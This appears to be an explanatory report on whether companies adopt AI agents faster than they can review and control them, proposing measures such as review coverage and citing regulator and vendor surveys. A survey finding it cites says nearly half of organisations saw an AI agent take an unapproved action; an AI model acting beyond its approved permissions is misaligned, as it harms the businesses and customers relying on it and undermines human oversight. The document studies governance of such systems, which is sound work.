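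A frequent outcome is useful for testing ratings only if it rises and falls with serious losses. In Spain, certified firms had fewer minor accidents but more deaths. The figure for deaths is fragile, but it illustrates that the two may not move together. Similarly, controls that prevent many of an agent's small mistakes, such as a check for duplicate orders, may do nothing about a bad model update that corrupts hundreds of orders in a day.

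Insurers are in the best position to test whether better ratings predict fewer failures, because they see both the incidents and the claims. A group of them could agree on one rating and one definition of a severe incident, rate customers at renewal, and pool the results. Within a year or two, they might learn whether the rating predicts severe incidents. Learning whether severe incidents predict large losses would take longer, but they could use the same records.

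## Is adoption moving faster than control?

A company can improve its controls every year and still end up with more unchecked AI agents if it adds them faster than it can check them. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the usual figures for adoption and control measure different things.

### Why the two are hard to compare

Adoption can be measured in firms, workers, agents, money spent or tasks done, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI.

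Large firms employ most American workers and are more likely to use AI, so a figure weighted by employment will be higher than a simple count of firms. But this probably explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms in one survey used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, which is still far below 78%. Another possible reason is that the survey behind the 78% questioned senior executives, who, Allen suggests, may know more about their firms' AI or feel pressure to report using it.

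Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6%, based on what they pay for. The estimate comes from Ramp's own customers, who may not resemble American businesses in general.

Evidence of control is usually a policy, a committee or a maturity rating, none of which can be compared directly with a number of agents. If the hypothetical distributor's maturity score rises from 67% to 77% while its number of agents quadruples, the two figures can't show whether it has more control than before.

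### Measures that share a unit

An assessor can avoid this problem by measuring adoption and control in the same unit. Four measures do this or come close:

- Review coverage is the share of an organisation's AI systems that have passed its own control review. It has nothing to do with insurance cover.
- Unreviewed systems are those that have not passed.
- Consequential actions per human reviewer is the number of actions that spend money, change records or are hard to undo, divided by the number of people who check them.
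- Time from deployment to first review is how long a system runs before anyone checks it.

The organisation first has to define what counts as a review. At the hypothetical distributor, someone outside the team that built the agent must confirm that it has an owner, suitable permissions and a working stop procedure.

Suppose the distributor's register grows from 200 agents to 800 in a year.

| Hypothetical measure | Start of the year | End of the year |
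|---|---|---|
| Agents on the register | 200 | 800 |
| Agents that have passed a review | 160 | 400 |
| Review coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Unreviewed agents | 40 | 400 |
| Consequential actions per reviewer per day | 100 | 300 |

Management could truthfully tell the board that the number of reviewed agents grew by 150%. A director who heard only this would probably conclude that control was improving, even though the share of agents that had been reviewed fell by 30 percentage points and the number of unreviewed agents rose tenfold.

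Review coverage falls whenever the number of agents grows by a larger percentage than the number of reviewed agents. The distributor would have needed 640 reviewed agents at the end of the year to keep coverage at 80%, and 760 to keep the number of unreviewed agents at 40. It added 600 agents but completed only 240 reviews, so at the same pace it would need another 20 months to clear the backlog, even if it launched no more agents.

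The 150% figure measures activity. EY's *ASIC signals urgency on AI-accelerated cyber risk* (2026) describes a letter in which ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, expects boards to receive reports on how well controls work from end to end, as well as on activity. The letter concerns cyber security, but the distributor's board needs both kinds of report too.

The reviewers' workload is also worrying. Over the year, the number of consequential actions they checked each day rose from 300 to 1,200, while the team grew only from three people to four. The average time available for each action fell from almost five minutes to about a minute and a half.

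#### How these measures can mislead

A review coverage figure is accurate only if the register is complete. Counting the 30 unregistered agents, the distributor's coverage at the start of the year was 70% rather than 80%.

Reviews also go out of date. If the developer has since replaced the model behind 250 of the 400 reviewed agents, only 150 have a current review, and coverage falls to 19%.

A simple count gives every agent equal weight, however dangerous it is. Suppose 150 of the 800 agents can spend money or change records without approval. If 140 of them have passed a review, the distributor has sensibly started with the riskiest. If only 40 have, the overall figure of 50% hides a serious problem, because 110 of the riskiest agents have not passed a review.

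The average time to first review tends to look too short because it leaves out agents that are still waiting. A better measure is the share of agents launched at least 30 days ago that were reviewed within their first 30 days. If the distributor launched 500 such agents during the year and reviewed 150 of them in time, the share is 30%.

Management can also raise coverage by making reviews easier to pass, so an assessor should repeat a few and see whether the agents still pass.

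### ASIC's comparison of 23 firms

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) is an unusually direct comparison of firms' use of AI with their governance of it, though much has changed since. ASIC collected information on 624 uses of AI at 23 firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. All of these uses affected consumers and were current or in development in December 2023. ASIC read the firms' policies, questioned the firms and met 12 of them in June 2024. It then grouped the firms by how much AI they used and how mature their governance was.

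| Use of AI | Maturity of governance | Firms | ASIC's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Low | 2 | Governance lagged use |
| Significant | High | 8 | Broadly aligned, but potentially under pressure |
| Low | Low | 9 | Broadly aligned |
| Low | High | 4 | Governance led use |

Governance clearly lagged behind AI use at only two firms, both relatively small and neither using or developing generative AI. ASIC deliberately chose firms it thought likely to use AI, so these two firms' 9% share of the sample is not an estimate for the industry. Nine of the firms whose governance was aligned with their AI use had little AI and no specific arrangements for governing it, so alignment doesn't always mean good control.

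The groups show where firms stood at one time, not how fast they were moving. The firms' plans are better evidence about speed. Of the 14 firms that intended to use more AI, 13 were planning to improve their governance or had begun to, and only one appeared to have made the improvements first.

ASIC also describes a firm that used an AI model to predict whether borrowers would default. About 10 months after launch, an internal report found that staff had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform and couldn't explain how it reached its scores. These scores could lead to people being refused credit. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. If the report was the first serious review, the model had been in use for about 10 months without one.

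Another firm had introduced a requirement to consider whether customers should know about its use of AI, but hadn't applied it to models already in use. A company can therefore tighten its policy without improving its control over existing systems.

### What regulators have found since

Gilbert + Tobin's *AI governance* reports that in March 2026 Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, said the review had revealed a growing governance gap. ASIC couldn't have measured growth because it examined the firms only once, though its 2024 report did predict that any gap would probably widen. APRA's warning in April 2026 that governance wasn't keeping up with AI adoption supports Longo's view, but included no figures.

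Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring as firms deployed more AI. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its testing of firms during the year. These examples help other firms recognise a problem, but can't show how common it is.

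A Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 financial firms found that 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, so some of the increase may not be real.

Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Counting firms with agents would exaggerate how much authority these firms had given the agents, which is a good reason to count consequential actions too.

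Most of the firms had formal AI governance, but they were more likely to control data risks before deployment than to monitor and review systems afterwards. Such a firm could have reviews for most of its systems at launch but few up-to-date ones a year later. 81% of the firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important third-party systems.

ITWeb's *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules* describes a discussion paper by South African regulators. The paper cites a 2024 survey in which fewer than three in ten institutions using AI had board-level oversight and processes for validating models. The regulators concluded that governance had not kept pace with adoption, but said this didn't mean adoption should slow.

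### How fast is adoption growing?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large, nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Economic Innovation Group reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share was 17.3%. Joining the two series would show adoption rising by 73% in two months, mostly because the question changed.

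Growth measured by the new question has been slower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use of between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. WeWork's analysis of later Census data found that use rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

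These figures count each firm once, however much AI it uses. The hypothetical distributor would count as one user whether it had 200 agents or 800.

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but it had no obvious reason to report that the share at smaller organisations hadn't grown.

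Both surveys suggest that larger organisations are driving the growth. Assessors should therefore worry most about review coverage at large companies, which may have more staff for reviews but also more systems to find.

### What sellers' surveys add

Companies that sell governance software have published much of the survey evidence that covers both AI agents and governance. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports on a 2026 survey by one such company, OneTrust. Of the respondents, 87% said their organisation encouraged the use of AI agents, including 47% with defined controls in place and 40% whose controls were still developing. Nearly half reported at least one incident in the past year in which an AI system or agent took an unapproved action.

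The 40% figure is fairly direct evidence that many organisations adopt AI before finishing their controls. Most executives in IBM's September survey also said they did this. But "still developing" could describe a company with no controls or one that is adding the last few.

OneTrust also found that heavier users report more problems. PPC Land's *OneTrust forecasts 5 governance shifts for AI accountability in 2026* (2026) reports that 90% of advanced adopters said AI had exposed limits in their separate governance processes, compared with 63% of those still experimenting. Adoption may have moved faster than control at the advanced companies. They may also have discovered weaknesses that the others share but haven't yet noticed.

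IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. Only 18% of banks had fully operational AI governance, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed its limits. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products, and SAS promotes governance as part of the solution.

In the same survey, 92% said at least one large language model had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. This figure does not measure how many such models each organisation has, so a bank with one out of 500 counts the same as a bank with 250. The hypothetical distributor would have been in the 92% at both the start and end of its year, although its unreviewed agents rose from 40 to 400.

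Adoption is probably ahead of control at many organisations, since regulators and sellers report similar weaknesses despite their different interests. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because none of these surveys reports review coverage for the same organisations at two dates.

### Does good governance speed adoption?

Many consultants and software companies argue that organisations with good governance can adopt AI faster and profit more from it. Protiviti, a consulting firm, and BoardProspects, an online community for directors, surveyed 772 directors and executives (Protiviti, 2026). Of the organisations reporting high returns on AI, 63% discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns.

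Protiviti presents regular board oversight as separating leaders from laggards. But success with AI could equally lead boards to discuss it more often. If the hypothetical distributor's agents saved it $2 million, its directors would probably want to hear about AI at every meeting. A company with more money to invest might also have both better AI and a more attentive board.

The survey's measures don't match the argument either. A board could spend every meeting demanding that managers launch agents faster, and a high return isn't the same as fast adoption. Respondents also judged their own returns. Protiviti reports that 93% of the high-return group were confident in their responsible AI strategy, but their confidence isn't evidence that the strategy works.

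McKinsey's survey has similar limits. Its "high performers" attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. They are more likely than others to be scaling agents and working on risks such as unauthorised actions. But they also spend more on AI, and an organisation with more agents has more risks to work on. There were only 92 high performers, so a figure near 50% for this group has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

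Other surveys portray governance as an obstacle. In OneTrust's survey, 96% of respondents said governance, risk or review requirements had slowed, paused or complicated at least one AI initiative. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on a survey of 200 technical staff and leaders, calls governance the biggest barrier to using AI across an organisation. Zapier sells automation software, so it would benefit from faster approvals. Neither finding shows that the delays were a mistake, because a review that stops a dangerous agent also delays an initiative.

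Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 46% of respondents to a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton named governance or compliance barriers as the top factor in AI projects that failed or underperformed. This finding could support either side, because such a barrier might be an excessive rule or the lack of a clear rule about who can approve a project.

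The hypothetical distributor could test the argument by choosing half of its new agent proposals at random for review within a week and sending the other half through the normal queue. After six months, it could compare how many useful agents were running in each group and how many serious errors they had made. If the first group had more useful agents and no more serious errors, quick reviews would have sped up adoption without weakening control. The trial wouldn't show that reviewing agents is faster than not reviewing them.

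### Do markets reward speed instead?

The opposing argument is that companies put speed first because customers and investors can see it. A restaurant owner notices that the hypothetical distributor now answers questions at midnight, but can't see whether an engineer has checked the answers. A rival that skips the checks can offer the same service sooner and at a lower price, and may look better until something goes wrong.

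Some companies feel this pressure. The firm whose credit model drew internal criticism told ASIC that it still planned to use more AI because it would otherwise fall behind competitors. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 63% of banking leaders said they would use a model they couldn't explain if it performed better than one they could. Developers face similar pressure, as shown by Anthropic's decision to no longer pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

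Investors have so far put little pressure on boards to slow down, since they rarely vote against directors over AI oversight. Faster adoption doesn't guarantee a financial return. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents attributing any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%, even as more large organisations scaled up their use of AI agents.

Business customers can demand more than investors because they negotiate contracts. Lewis Silkin reports that UK financial firms increasingly focus on audit rights, incident management and model updates when they negotiate with AI suppliers. A supplier that can't offer these may lose the sale. Audit rights are of little use if the customer never exercises them, but financial firms have a reason to, because their regulators may ask about their suppliers. A restaurant chain, for example, has less reason to insist on such terms.

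Customers might also pay more for control if they could verify it, just as the hypothetical distributor's insurer gave a bigger discount for a proven check on gas advice than for one that existed only on paper.

Regulators can also make poor control more visible. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The regulator will then hear about some failures before they harm customers, but customers and investors will benefit only if it acts on the reports or publishes what it learns.

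The argument that markets reward speed is more convincing than the opposing surveys, because it explains why a well-run company might still neglect its controls over AI. It applies less to companies whose customers, insurers or regulators check those controls themselves.

### When slow adoption is a cost

Waiting for a review can cost more than the review saves. Suppose the hypothetical distributor plans an agent that would save $20,000 a month but have a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million fire. A review that halved that chance would reduce the expected loss by $50,000 a year. A one-month delay would cost $20,000 in lost savings, which the review would make up within five months. A six-month delay would cost $120,000, which would take more than two years to make up.

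The distributor shouldn't skip the review, especially since a fire could also kill someone. It could hire another reviewer, or launch the agent for questions about delivery dates and have an engineer answer gas questions until the review is finished. Reviewing the riskiest functions first would avoid most of the risk and still bring most of the savings.

Slow adoption can also weaken a company's security. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, wants institutions to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, including becoming less competitive and less able to detect and manage cyber threats. A bank that delays a tool for finding weaknesses in its software may be more exposed than one that uses the tool with imperfect controls.

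Some organisations that seem cautious about AI have employees who use it without approval. In OneTrust's survey, 33% of respondents said employees had used unapproved AI tools because approved ones weren't available quickly enough. A company that takes six months to approve an agent may therefore have low official adoption but know little about what its staff are using.

Suppose the hypothetical distributor bans new agents for ten months so its reviewers can work through the backlog. They review 200 more agents, and reported coverage rises from 50% to 75%. But the sales team doesn't want to wait and sets up 100 agents on personal accounts. True coverage is then 67%, and the distributor has 300 unreviewed agents instead of the 200 it reports.

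The ban would still have improved coverage, but the 100 hidden agents might be more dangerous than the queued agents they replaced, because nobody has limited their permissions or knows how to stop them. Before concluding that the distributor was cautious, an assessor should search its expense claims and network records for AI services, and ask the sales team how it managed without new agents for ten months.
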